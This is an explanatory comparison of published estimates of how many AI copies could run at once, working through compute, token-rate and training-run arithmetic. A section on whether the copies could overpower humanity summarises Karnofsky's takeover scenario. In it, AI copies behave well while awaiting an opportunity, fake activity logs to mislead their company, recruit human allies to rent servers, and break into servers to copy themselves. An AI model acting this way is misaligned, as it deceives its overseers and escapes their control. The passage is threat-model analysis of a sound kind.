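# Published estimates of how many AI workers could run at once, compared

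## What the estimates count and the division behind them

A trained AI model is, physically, a very large file of numbers. A company that holds the file can load it onto many groups of chips at once, and each running instance can do its own work. The number of AI workers therefore depends mostly on how many chips there are and how much computation each worker needs. Several writers have tried to put a figure on that number for systems that can do the work of a person at a computer. From lowest to highest, the best-known figures are:

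- 200,000 to 300,000 copies during 2027, in *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American AI company.
- 7 million "digital workers" on the chips OpenAI already had, from the research group Epoch AI (2025).
- "Millions" of copies, from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, in a 2024 essay and again in *The Adolescence of Technology*.
- 100 million human-equivalents, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024).
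- Several hundred million copies "for about a year each", from Holden Karnofsky in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes.

Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner both also mention billions, which Karnofsky places after AI systems start earning money to rent more hardware and Aschenbrenner places by the end of the decade. With those figures included, the highest estimate is roughly ten thousand times the lowest. Part of that gap comes from differences in units, since some figures count copies, some count the human labour the copies would replace, and one counts years of running time.

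### The division

All of the figures rest on some version of one division:

**human-speed workers = (available computation × compute share) ÷ running cost per copy**

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as one multiplication. The total computation used to train a model is measured in FLOP, and the rate at which a building full of chips can compute is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

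Chips differ in speed, so forecasters convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, puts the H100 at about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a later chip rated at 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s counts as six. These are rated speeds, and chips that run models for users achieve much less. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips achieve between 5% and 30% of their rating.

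An estimate can count or forecast the chips directly, or infer their number from the size of a training run. The second method assumes training-compute reuse, meaning that the chips that trained a model are then used to run copies of it. Amodei states this assumption explicitly, and Karnofsky's whole calculation depends on it. It is useful because a forecaster who has already guessed how much computation it takes to train a human-level model doesn't need a separate guess about the company's chips. The resulting estimate can be too low, because the company may own many chips that it didn't use in the training run, or too high, because it may need the training chips for its next model.

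The compute share is the fraction of the counted chips that an estimate assigns to running AI workers. Dean assigns 6% of the leading company's chips in 2027 to running AI researchers and the rest to experiments, training, synthetic data and paying customers. Epoch AI assigns about 44% of OpenAI's chips to running models. Karnofsky's calculation assigns 100%. The highest share is almost 17 times the lowest, so the estimates would differ widely even if they agreed on the chips and the models.

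### What one copy costs to run

The running cost per copy is the computation per second needed to run one copy at human speed. For a language model it has two parts:

**running cost per copy = 2 FLOP × active parameters × human token rate**

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. Parameters are the numbers in the model's file, and the active parameters are those used for a given token. In many current models, most parameters are inactive for any one token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that the 2 in the formula counts the one multiplication and one addition that each active parameter takes part in per token. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, the OpenAI model of 2025, has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which gives 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

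The human token rate is the number of tokens per second that an estimate treats as equal to one working human. People do not work in tokens, so the rate is a judgement, and it varies between estimates. Aschenbrenner uses 100 tokens a minute, or about 1.7 a second, with a person's internal monologue in mind. Epoch AI starts from a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second. *AI 2027* sets human thinking speed at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens. With the same chips and model, Aschenbrenner's rate yields about eight times as many workers as the *AI 2027* rate.

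The rate also depends on working hours. Epoch AI assumes that a person thinks for eight hours a day and gets through about 240,000 tokens, so a copy that runs at the same pace around the clock counts as three workers. Aschenbrenner's human-equivalents also run day and night, but each counts as one. Epoch AI also sets the rate another way, by estimating how many tokens a model needs to finish a task that takes a person an hour. That gives 800,000 to 8 million tokens per working day, at least three times as many as the thinking-speed method gives.

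Some estimates use the human brain, rather than tokens, to work out how much computation each AI worker needs. Karnofsky uses 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, which is within the range of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation that human-level AI would need partly by comparison with brains. The choice of method can matter more than any single number in it. Epoch AI got about 100,000 workers instead of 7 million when it divided OpenAI's computation by a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

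The 2-FLOP rule also leaves out some of the work. A model relates each new token to the text before it, a step called attention, which takes more computation as that text gets longer. For every token the model writes, the chips must also fetch the parameters and a stored record of the earlier text from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, so output speed is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves out of memory. Operators compensate by serving many users from one fetch. For a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the open model Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI calculates that total output rises until about 870 users share the rack, if each request has 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. Beyond that point, another user only slows down the rest. With 25,000 tokens to read, the limit drops to about 130 users.

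How much a copy has to read therefore makes a large difference. Epoch AI estimates that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in place at the end of 2025 could write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Most of that fortyfold drop comes from the reading. The totals for tokens read and written together are about 180 billion and 65 billion per second, less than a threefold drop. An estimate that counts only the tokens a worker writes will give far too many workers if the job involves reading long documents or a lot of code.

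### Three quantities that pass for a population

The simplest count is the number of concurrent copies, which are separate instances of a model running at the same time. The figures of 200,000 and 300,000 in *AI 2027* are counts of this kind. They don't measure how fast each copy works, and a copy may be only part of a worker. *AI 2027* equates its 200,000 copies with 50,000 top human coders working at 30 times normal speed, because each artificial coder is a group of copies that hand subtasks to one another.

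The number of human-equivalents is the number of concurrent copies times their speed multiple, which is how many times faster than a human one copy thinks or works. It tells us how many human-speed workers would do the same amount of thinking. The division above gives this number directly, and Aschenbrenner uses it as his unit. Epoch AI's digital workers are also human-equivalents, though that count is based on an eight-hour workday. Thinking speed and working speed can differ. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, 30x speed means that tasks take a thirtieth of the time, even if the AI doesn't write or think 30 times faster. A copy that writes quickly but makes many false starts has a high multiple for thinking speed and a modest one for working speed.

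The number of human-equivalents depends on how the operator sets up the chips as well as on the chips themselves, because a company cannot trade copies for speed at a fixed rate. Dean gives the example of a thousand specialised chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With as many copies as memory allows, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. Set up for speed, with the model spread over groups of ten chips and few copies on each group, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. Each copy is 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

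Copy-years measure the total running time that a fixed amount of computation allows. One copy running for a year is one copy-year. The calculation divides the total computation (FLOP) by the rate at which one copy uses it (FLOP/s), which gives copy-seconds that convert to copy-years. Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is of this kind, but people quoting it tend to leave out "for about a year each." Without that duration, the figure does not determine how many copies run at once. For example, 12 million copy-years could be 12 million copies running for a year or 144 million running for a month.

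### One set of chips, three headlines

A hypothetical company shows how much the three can differ. It owns 200,000 H100-equivalents, and for simplicity each delivers its full 10^15 FLOP/s, for a total of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The company used all of them for three months to train a model with 500 billion active parameters, and now uses half of them to run copies of it.

Each token takes 2 × 500 billion, or 10^12, FLOP. At a human rate of 10 tokens per second, a copy needs 10^13 FLOP/s. The company runs its copies at 100 tokens per second, a speed multiple of 10. The training run lasted about 7.9 million seconds and used 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

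| Quantity reported | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent copies | 10^20 FLOP/s ÷ (10^12 FLOP × 100 tokens per second) | 1 million |
| Human-equivalents | 1 million copies × speed multiple of 10 | 10 million |
| Copy-years at human speed | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^13 FLOP/s, converted to years | 5 million |

All three headlines are correct, but they respond to different changes. If an analyst equates a human with 2 tokens per second instead of 10, the human-equivalents rise to 50 million and the copy-years to 25 million, while the company still runs 1 million copies. If training the same model had taken six months, the copy-years would double to 10 million with the same number of chips. Copy-years calculated from a training run depend on how long the run lasted, and the chips can keep running after they have repeated that amount of work.

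### What people compare the number with

Epoch AI is interested in how AI workers could affect economic growth. If labour limits growth, and the number of chips can double in a year while the human population cannot, then AI that fully replaced human workers could speed up growth a great deal. Its estimate of 7 million AI workers is more than three times the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's workforce is still about a hundred times larger than the AI one.

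The same 7 million is large compared with the workforce of a single research field. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Aschenbrenner also compares 100 million automated researchers with the few hundred people who do such work at a leading laboratory, to argue that AI could take over and accelerate AI research. The choice of unit can also make a large workforce seem small. The 300,000 copies in *AI 2027* are about as many as the people in a mid-sized city, but they run at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each does about a year of human work every week.

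Karnofsky compares the copies with humanity because he is asking whether AI systems with only human-level ability could defeat everyone else through numbers and resources. Several hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He assumes each copy can do more or less any intellectual task a person can. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million applies only to tasks that AI could already perform in 2025, and Epoch AI warns against reading it as 7 million jobs that OpenAI could fill.

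## Copies run on the training computers, as estimated by Karnofsky and Davidson

Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies assumes that the computers used to train a model are then used to run copies of it. This produces a large number because training a large model takes vastly more computation than running one copy. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the same reasoning in 2023 to estimate that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4. Amodei's essay and the 2024 post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* make the same assumption and arrive at millions of copies. A "compute overhang" means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software.

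### Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years

The calculation fits in a footnote to Karnofsky's Cold Takes post. He assumes that a human-level model takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run:

**10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years**

The 10^16 seconds would be enough to run 317 million copies for a year, about 1.2 billion for 100 days, or 3.9 billion for a month. Karnofsky rounds the total to 300 million copy-years.

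The length of the training run is the natural running time to choose, because that is how long the company's chips took to do 10^30 FLOP. If training lasted a year, those chips can run 317 million copies continuously. If it lasted 100 days, the company must own more than three times as many chips, which can run 1.2 billion copies. Karnofsky doesn't say how long he expects training to take, but leading models have often trained for around 100 days, so "about a year each" probably understates how many copies could run at once. However, doing 10^30 FLOP requires a very large number of chips, about 32 million H100-equivalents running at their full rated speed for a year, or about 116 million for 100 days.

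Karnofsky bases both inputs on Cotra's biological anchors report, but neither is her central value. He assumes that running one copy takes about a tenth of the compute in her central estimate, which alone makes the estimated number of copies about ten times larger.

Cotra estimates both how much computation a developer could afford in a given year and how much a transformative model would need. Karnofsky's training figure of 10^30 FLOP is about ten times her central estimate of what will be available in 2036. It is also around the 30th percentile of what she thinks a model will need under her "short horizon" assumption, in which the model can learn from tasks that take only a short time to complete. He chose these values to describe a world in which human-level AI arrives fairly soon, around 2036, and says Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher number.

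This is true only if a later arrival also means a much bigger training run. Each step up in Cotra's task length, from minutes to hours to years, multiplies the training requirement by about a thousand. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run, her central estimate, the compute used for a 10^33 FLOP training run would provide about 32 billion copy-years. If 10^30 FLOP turned out to be enough for training, that compute would provide only 32 million.

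Karnofsky reaches "billions" without a further calculation. He expects the first copies to earn money, which their owner can spend on buying or renting more hardware, and to research how to use the hardware more efficiently. Both would allow more copies to run, and those copies could then earn more money and do more research. Starting from 317 million copies, a tenfold fall in the computing power each one needs would bring the total above 3 billion. A tenfold increase in chips might be harder to get quickly, since the original run already uses ten times what Cotra expected a developer to have available, and there may not be many chips left to rent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to starting from one company's training run and thinks all the world's chips should count.

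A developer could also spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the model. This shortage seems unlikely to last, because investors who funded a speculative training run should be willing to spend the same amount again once the model can do human-level work.

### Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Davidson applied the method to a model that already existed. He gave the working in footnotes to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and repeated the figures in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023). The calculation has four steps:

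1. Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so the chips delivered about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
2. A model trained with that much computation should have about 500 billion parameters, so each token takes about 10^12 FLOP.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3 million tokens per second.
4. At a human token rate of 10 per second, that is 300,000 copies.

The first step starts from the computation that the chips actually did, so it already accounts for the gap between their rated and real speed during training, but not for their usually lower efficiency when generating text.

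The estimated number of copies isn't very sensitive to the size of the training run. Epoch AI later put GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third less, but a smaller run also implies a smaller model that needs less compute to run. The same method gives about 250,000 copies with that figure. The human token rate affects the count more directly. Davidson's calculation uses 10 tokens per second, but in the interview he describes each copy as producing 10 words per second. Ten words are about 13 tokens, and using that rate would reduce the count to about 225,000.

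Davidson sets each copy's speed to the human rate, so his 300,000 is the number of both concurrent copies and human-equivalents. The copies match humans only in the amount of text, because GPT-4 could not do most of what a human professional does. Davidson's post refers to the number of tasks a model could perform in parallel, which is a more careful description.

### Why bigger models allow more copies

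Davidson expects the number of copies that the training chips can run to rise as models get bigger, even though each copy needs more computing power. In the interview he says that the chips used to train GPT-5 would run 3 million copies of it, and the chips used to train GPT-6 would run 30 million copies of GPT-6.

The reason lies in how training costs grow. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. Two of these process the token, as in ordinary running, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameters. Developers also need more text for a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a given training budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Together these give:

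**training FLOP = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²**

Dividing by the length of the training run gives the computing rate of the chips. One copy uses 2 × parameters × human token rate, so dividing again gives:

**copies = 60 × parameters ÷ (training seconds × human token rate)**

For GPT-4, the formula gives 60 × 500 billion ÷ (9.9 million × 10), or about 300,000 copies. Davidson assumes that each later model has ten times the parameters and ten times the training text of the one before. If the training run also stays the same length, the formula reproduces his other two figures.

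| Model, as Davidson imagines it | Parameters | Training FLOP | Running cost per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^13 FLOP/s | 300,000 |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^27 | 10^14 FLOP/s | 3 million |
| GPT-6 | 5 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^29 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 30 million |

With each generation, the company needs 100 times as many chips for training, while each copy needs only ten times as much computing power to run. The increase in copies comes entirely from the extra chips. If the company kept its old chips and trained for 100 times as long, it would get a model ten times bigger and could run only a tenth as many copies.

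More training computation also makes the copies better. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* models a company's AI output as proportional to the computation it uses to run copies, multiplied by its training computation raised to some power, probably around 1. On that model, doubling both kinds of computation gives about four times the output.

Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have 5 trillion parameters, but Epoch AI guesses that the real one has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. Developers train smaller models on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends because, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, this makes a model cheaper to run without making it worse. For a fixed training budget and run length, the number of copies grows with the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter. A company that uses 2,000 tokens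 per parameter instead of 20 gets a model a tenth of the size and can run ten times as many copies. Davidson's assumption about model size therefore makes his formula give too few copies for a training run of a given size.

### When the training run is small

If human-level AI takes little compute to train, the formula for reusing training compute predicts a small population, even though such a model should be easy to run in large numbers. Lukas Finnveden, in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023), derives the same relationship between model size and copies, and addresses this case by considering chips the developer doesn't own. A small training run uses only a small part of the world's computing capacity, so the developer, its customers or a government could run the model on the rest.

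Finnveden uses this to calculate a minimum number of tokens per second. He puts the world's AI chips in 2023 at 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s and supposes that people would want to use at least a quarter of them, or 10^21 FLOP/s, to run human-level AI. Under the Chinchilla rule, the largest model that this quarter could train in a year would have about 11 trillion parameters. He allows 4 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 2, because chips reach only about half of their rated speed. The same chips could then run the model at about 23 million tokens per second. This is a minimum because they could not have trained a larger model in a year, and a smaller one would produce more tokens per second.

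At Davidson's human token rate, 23 million tokens per second is equivalent to 2.3 million humans. Finnveden instead divides the 23 million by 50 tokens per second, his guess at how fast a single copy might run, and gets about 500,000 concurrent copies. He notes that 25% is probably too high because many chips lack the memory to run such a large model efficiently.

Finnveden is more interested in what this means for the order of events. The minimum estimate is far larger than the number of human AI researchers. If each token were worth a second of a researcher's thinking, AI would already be doing much more research than people. So when AI first matches the total contribution of human researchers, an average token must be worth much less than that. The work would come from systems that think at great length, split tasks into small pieces, or generate many possible solutions and choose among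 them. Finnveden thinks this would make early systems easier to supervise, because people could follow each small step. He acknowledges that the argument assumes quantity can make up for lower ability. If it can't, human researchers would do most of the work until AI became good enough, and then AI would far surpass them.

Davidson gives a much larger number in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He imagines a human-level model that takes 10^36 FLOP to train, ten times the median in Cotra's report, and 10^16 FLOP/s to run. He supposes that training uses 10% of the world's available computation that year, and that another 10% runs copies that do AI software research. That second 10% is also 10^36 FLOP, enough to run one copy for 10^20 seconds, or about 3 trillion copies for a year.

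Davidson uses this example to argue that developers would reach human-level AI before they had this much computing capacity, not as a forecast. The example would take about 80 million times the capacity that Finnveden counted in 2023. With so much computation to spare, developers could take a model with less training and let it think for longer on each task, and so reach human-level performance earlier. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the report's own forecast as AI taking about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

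### Where the thousandfold difference comes from

Karnofsky's 317 million is about a thousand times Davidson's 300,000. The table gives Karnofsky's copies a running time of one year.

| | Karnofsky | Davidson, GPT-4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 10^30 | 3 × 10^25 | 33,000 |
| Running time | 1 year | 115 days | 3.2 |
| Computing rate | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 10,000 |
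| Running cost per copy | 10^14 FLOP/s | 10^13 FLOP/s | 10 |
| Concurrent copies | 317 million | 300,000 | 1,000 |

Karnofsky assumes 10,000 times as much computing power as Davidson and allots ten times as much to each copy. Most of the difference between their estimates therefore arises because Karnofsky describes chips that might exist in 2036, while Davidson describes chips that OpenAI used for a model it released in 2023.

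Davidson's hypothetical GPT-6 is a better comparison because its training chips deliver about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, almost exactly the same as Karnofsky's. They run 30 million copies instead of 300 million, and the whole difference comes from the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky uses 10^14 FLOP/s, from the low side of a range of brain estimates, whereas Davidson's scaling rule gives 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of that size. Applying Davidson's rule to Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP training run would give about 17 million copies for a year.

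It is unclear which estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy is more realistic. The move towards smaller models supports Karnofsky's lower figure, but that figure would be too low if the first human-level systems had to think for a long time about each task.

### Models that need to think for longer

Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them write long chains of reasoning before answering. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that each answer then takes more computation, so the same chips can run fewer copies. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to do the same work, the number of human-equivalents falls by a factor of 100.

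Ryan Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* (2024), argues that for this reason the estimates by Karnofsky, Davidson and Finnveden may be far too high for the first systems that can replace top experts. His rough calculation uses money instead of FLOP. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation in 2024. If spending triples every year, a leading company will spend about $15 million an hour three years later. Greenblatt supposes that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI of the same quality costs ten times as much. The budget would then pay for 5,000 AI experts at once. They would work about four times as many hours as people, so they would match about 20,000 human experts.

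Greenblatt doesn't expect the number to stay that low. He estimates that GPT-4o mini, released about a year and a half after GPT-4, was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper, a twentyfold improvement per year. He admits that he picked a striking example, but he expects AI systems to speed up the research behind such improvements. With a fiftyfold improvement per year, 20,000 human-equivalents would become a million in a year. In a later exchange he said that the period of scarcity might last three months or less. Even so, the scarcity would come just when the first human-level systems appeared, and a company with 20,000 AI experts could do much less than one with 300 million.

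*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, predates reasoning models and leads to a similarly small number. Barak assumes that a person speaks about 10,000 tokens an hour, and multiplies by 10 to 100 to cover silent thought and repeated attempts. That gives 28 to 280 tokens per second, compared with Davidson's 10. At 2022 prices, Barak estimates that a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion to train and $100 to $1,000 per hour to run as the equivalent of one person. Spending the training budget again would pay to run only about 6,000 to 57,000 copies for a year. Prices have fallen a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date. But they show that reusing the training computers doesn't guarantee millions of workers if each one needs hundreds of tokens per second and the chips generate text inefficiently.

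### Could the copies overpower humanity?

Karnofsky asks whether the copies could defeat humanity and sets aside why they might turn against people. Other writers had already argued that a superintelligent system could win by inventing new weapons or manipulating people, abilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". Karnofsky's argument requires only that the copies have ordinary human abilities and exist in very large numbers.

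Karnofsky expects each copy to be as skilled as an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a financial trader. Hundreds of millions of them could earn enough to build an economy as large as the human one. They would have no bodies, but they could pay or threaten people to act for them and operate robots remotely. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

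Karnofsky thinks it would be difficult to stop the copies by switching off the servers once AI was doing useful work throughout the economy. The copies could behave well while they waited for a good opportunity, as people do before a revolution. Meanwhile, they could get human allies to rent servers for them, or fake their activity logs so that a company believed its AI workers were busy with its own projects. He calls a place where they could operate safely an "AI headquarters". He also doubts that competition between companies and governments would protect people, because the outcome would depend on whether the AI systems sided with one another.

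Karnofsky says that we would have a problem if the AI population were "in the same ballpark" as the human one, but 300 million copies would equal only 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. If a copy that works around the clock counts as three workers, the share rises to about a fifth. The AI population would match the human workforce only with a shorter training run, which would mean more chips, or after the later growth to billions. With Davidson's estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, the starting population would be only 17 million, and nearly all of the copies needed to match the human workforce would have to come from later growth.

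There are also practical reasons to doubt that several hundred million copies could do so much so soon, including the cost of the training run. At 2021 prices, 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion. If the price of computation halves every two and a half to four years, the cost in 2036 would be roughly $160 billion to $740 billion, but Cotra expected the maximum spending on a single run to reach only about $100 billion by 2040. A government might have to pay for it, and might then use the copies for weapons research, surveillance or securing raw materials rather than to make money. Rival states would have strong reasons to steal the model or attack the data centres, so the first developer might have only a year or two before others caught up.

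Putting the copies to work would also be difficult. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would need to write job descriptions, set up a hierarchy and stop people from duplicating one another's work. Products also need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, however many scientists worked on the original idea.

These points are stronger objections to the speed of Karnofsky's scenario than to its outcome. Scientific research divides into separate projects more easily than most work does, AI systems could manage other AI systems, and a company with valuable inventions could borrow against them long before it had anything to sell. Military competition might make a takeover easier, because a government that feared sabotage would probably put its AI systems in a hardened site with its own power supply, which is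 roughly what Karnofsky means by an AI headquarters.

Barak raises the more basic problem that a copy of a model takes up physical space. In 2022 a leading model already needed dozens of processors just to hold its parameters, and he expected future models to need more, so he thought making many copies would be difficult. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds for the company that trained the model. One loaded model can work on many tasks at once, so the company doesn't need dozens of processors for each worker. In Epoch AI's example, 870 users could share a rack of 72 chips.

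Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level systems. He thinks it might be more dangerous, because a single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more hardware with little competition. The escaped AI would first have to find dozens of suitable processors connected closely enough to run a large model, and use them without the owner noticing. Karnofsky answers that computer security is poor and that human allies could rent the machines openly, so the operation would look like a trading firm from the outside. The size of the original training run hardly matters in this scenario, because the population could start with one copy and its growth would depend on how many of the world's chips it could rent or steal.

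## Amodei's country of geniuses and Steinhardt's GPT-2030

Amodei also assumes that a company will run copies of a model on the chips that trained it, but he gives only the resulting estimate. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published a similar forecast a year earlier and gave nearly all of his inputs. Both describe millions of copies, or close to it, each working faster than a person. They differ on how many human workers those copies are worth, mainly because they measure human speed differently.

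### Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the good that "powerful AI" could do in the five to ten years after it arrives. By his definition, powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and can work alone for days or weeks. The resources used to train it can run "millions of instances of it", which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. He sums up these properties as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

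The speed estimate comes from a footnote about 2024 models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. Amodei notes that larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and that these effects had roughly cancelled out by then.

A model that writes a 500-word page in 20 seconds produces 25 words, or about 33 tokens, per second. Someone who needs ten minutes to write the page takes 30 times as long, which is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times. Someone who reads it at 300 words a minute takes 100 seconds, or five times as long as the model, which is below that range. People think much faster than they write, and compared with a thinking speed of 380 words a minute, the rate Epoch AI uses, the model is only about four times faster, so a million copies equal about 4 million human-equivalents instead of 10 to 100 million.

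Amodei doesn't give the training computation, model size, length of the training run or number of chips. "Millions" is also vague, and the next item on his list refers to "each of these million copies". He also doesn't say whether the chips could run that many copies at full speed, although running more copies at once usually slows each one down.

The Chinchilla rule can fill in the missing inputs. If the training run lasts 100 days and the same chips then run 1 million copies, each writing 33 tokens per second, the model would have about 5 trillion parameters and take about 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, roughly 100 times as much as GPT-4. The cluster would need about a million H100s running at a third of their rated speed, equivalent to about 320,000 at full speed. A smaller model trained on more text would need fewer chips. Running a million copies therefore doesn't require an extraordinary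 training run. Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 assumes a run about three times larger than this one.

In notes on the essay, Lockwood infers from Amodei's sentence that training takes about a million times the resources of running the model. This is true of the number of chips in use at one time, but not necessarily of total computation.

### The country of 50 million

Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, with the same speeds and the same date of about 2027. He then asks what would happen if a literal country of geniuses appeared somewhere in the world. "Imagine, say, 50 million people", he writes, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. He asks the reader to take the role of a major state's national security adviser, who has to judge whether the country is hostile, whether a dictator might control it, and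 whether it could cause mass unemployment even if it were peaceful.

Amodei doesn't explain how 50 million relates to "millions of instances". If it is a number of human-equivalents, several combinations of the figures in his definition would produce it.

| Concurrent copies | Human-equivalents at 10 times human speed | Human-equivalents at 100 times human speed | Speed multiple that gives 50 million |
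|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5 million | 50 million | 100 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 50 |
| 2 million | 20 million | 200 million | 25 |
| 5 million | 50 million | 500 million | 10 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 5 |

Within Amodei's range of speeds, 50 million human-equivalents could be anywhere from 500,000 copies running at 100 times human speed to 5 million copies running at 10 times. Two million copies at the highest speed would make 200 million human-equivalents, so 50 million is fairly modest by his definition.

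The figures fit less well if the 50 million are separate copies. Amodei adds that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", so the country can take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Fifty million copies thinking at ten times human speed would be equivalent to 500 million people, and at 200 times human speed they would be equivalent to 10 billion, more than the Earth's population. Amodei does not make clear whether the 50 million already includes the speed advantage.

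Amodei evidently means the 50 million as an illustration. He introduces it with "say", calls the comparison an analogy, and uses it to get the reader to take the risks seriously. The adviser would have much the same worries about a country of 10 million or 500 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei asked readers to imagine powerful AI as a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which makes the figure sound more like a description of the system. The millions of instances in Amodei's definition are a better choice for an estimate, with the assumed speed stated separately.

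In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that one was likely if AI kept improving for only another year or two with more computation.

### Steinhardt's 1.8 million years of work

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Steinhardt projects the abilities, speed and number of copies of a large language model in 2030, which he calls GPT-2030. He estimates that the amount of computation used to train it could run 1.8 million copies at human speed for a year.

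Steinhardt starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training it took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and running it takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the training computation is enough for about 9 × 10^11 tokens. He assumes a person thinks at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, those tokens equal about 3,400 years of human thinking.

For 2030, Steinhardt takes the geometric mean of two forecasts of training computation, 4.7 × 10^28 and 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and gets about 10^28, which is 33,000 times GPT-3's total. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of copy-years grows with the square root of training computation, so it rises about 180-fold, to 620,000. GPT-3 was about four times too large for its training budget, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 2.5 million copy-years.

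Steinhardt then lowers the result because developers may run out of text. If high-quality text were a strict limit, the increase since GPT-3 would be 8-fold instead of 180-fold. If developers could generate good training text with their own models, it might be 300-fold, because making the text would add to the training computation. He settles on about 100-fold and reports 1.8 million years. His rounded factors multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with his range of 400,000 to 10 million, which he gives a 50% chance of containing the true value.

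The human token rate matters more. Steinhardt chose 380 words a minute because it is close to people's reading and listening speeds, and because one study found that people think in flashes of words at about that rate. In the same study, expanding those flashes into full sentences raised the rate to about 4,200 words a minute. Using that figure would reduce the 1.8 million years to about 160,000.

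### From years of work to copies

Steinhardt's median forecast is that each copy will work at 5 times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20 times. He based this partly on tests in which models counted up from 1. In April 2023, GPT-4 produced about 370 words a minute, roughly human thinking speed, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo was about three times faster. After studying trends in models and chips for more than ten hours, he was still very unsure whether future models would be faster or slower.

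Steinhardt says that GPT-2030, working at 5 times human speed, could finish its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, or a fifth of a year. This implies 1.8 million concurrent copies, which at that speed would do the work of 9 million humans. He also describes running fewer copies at much higher speeds, an idea more important to Aschenbrenner's estimate.

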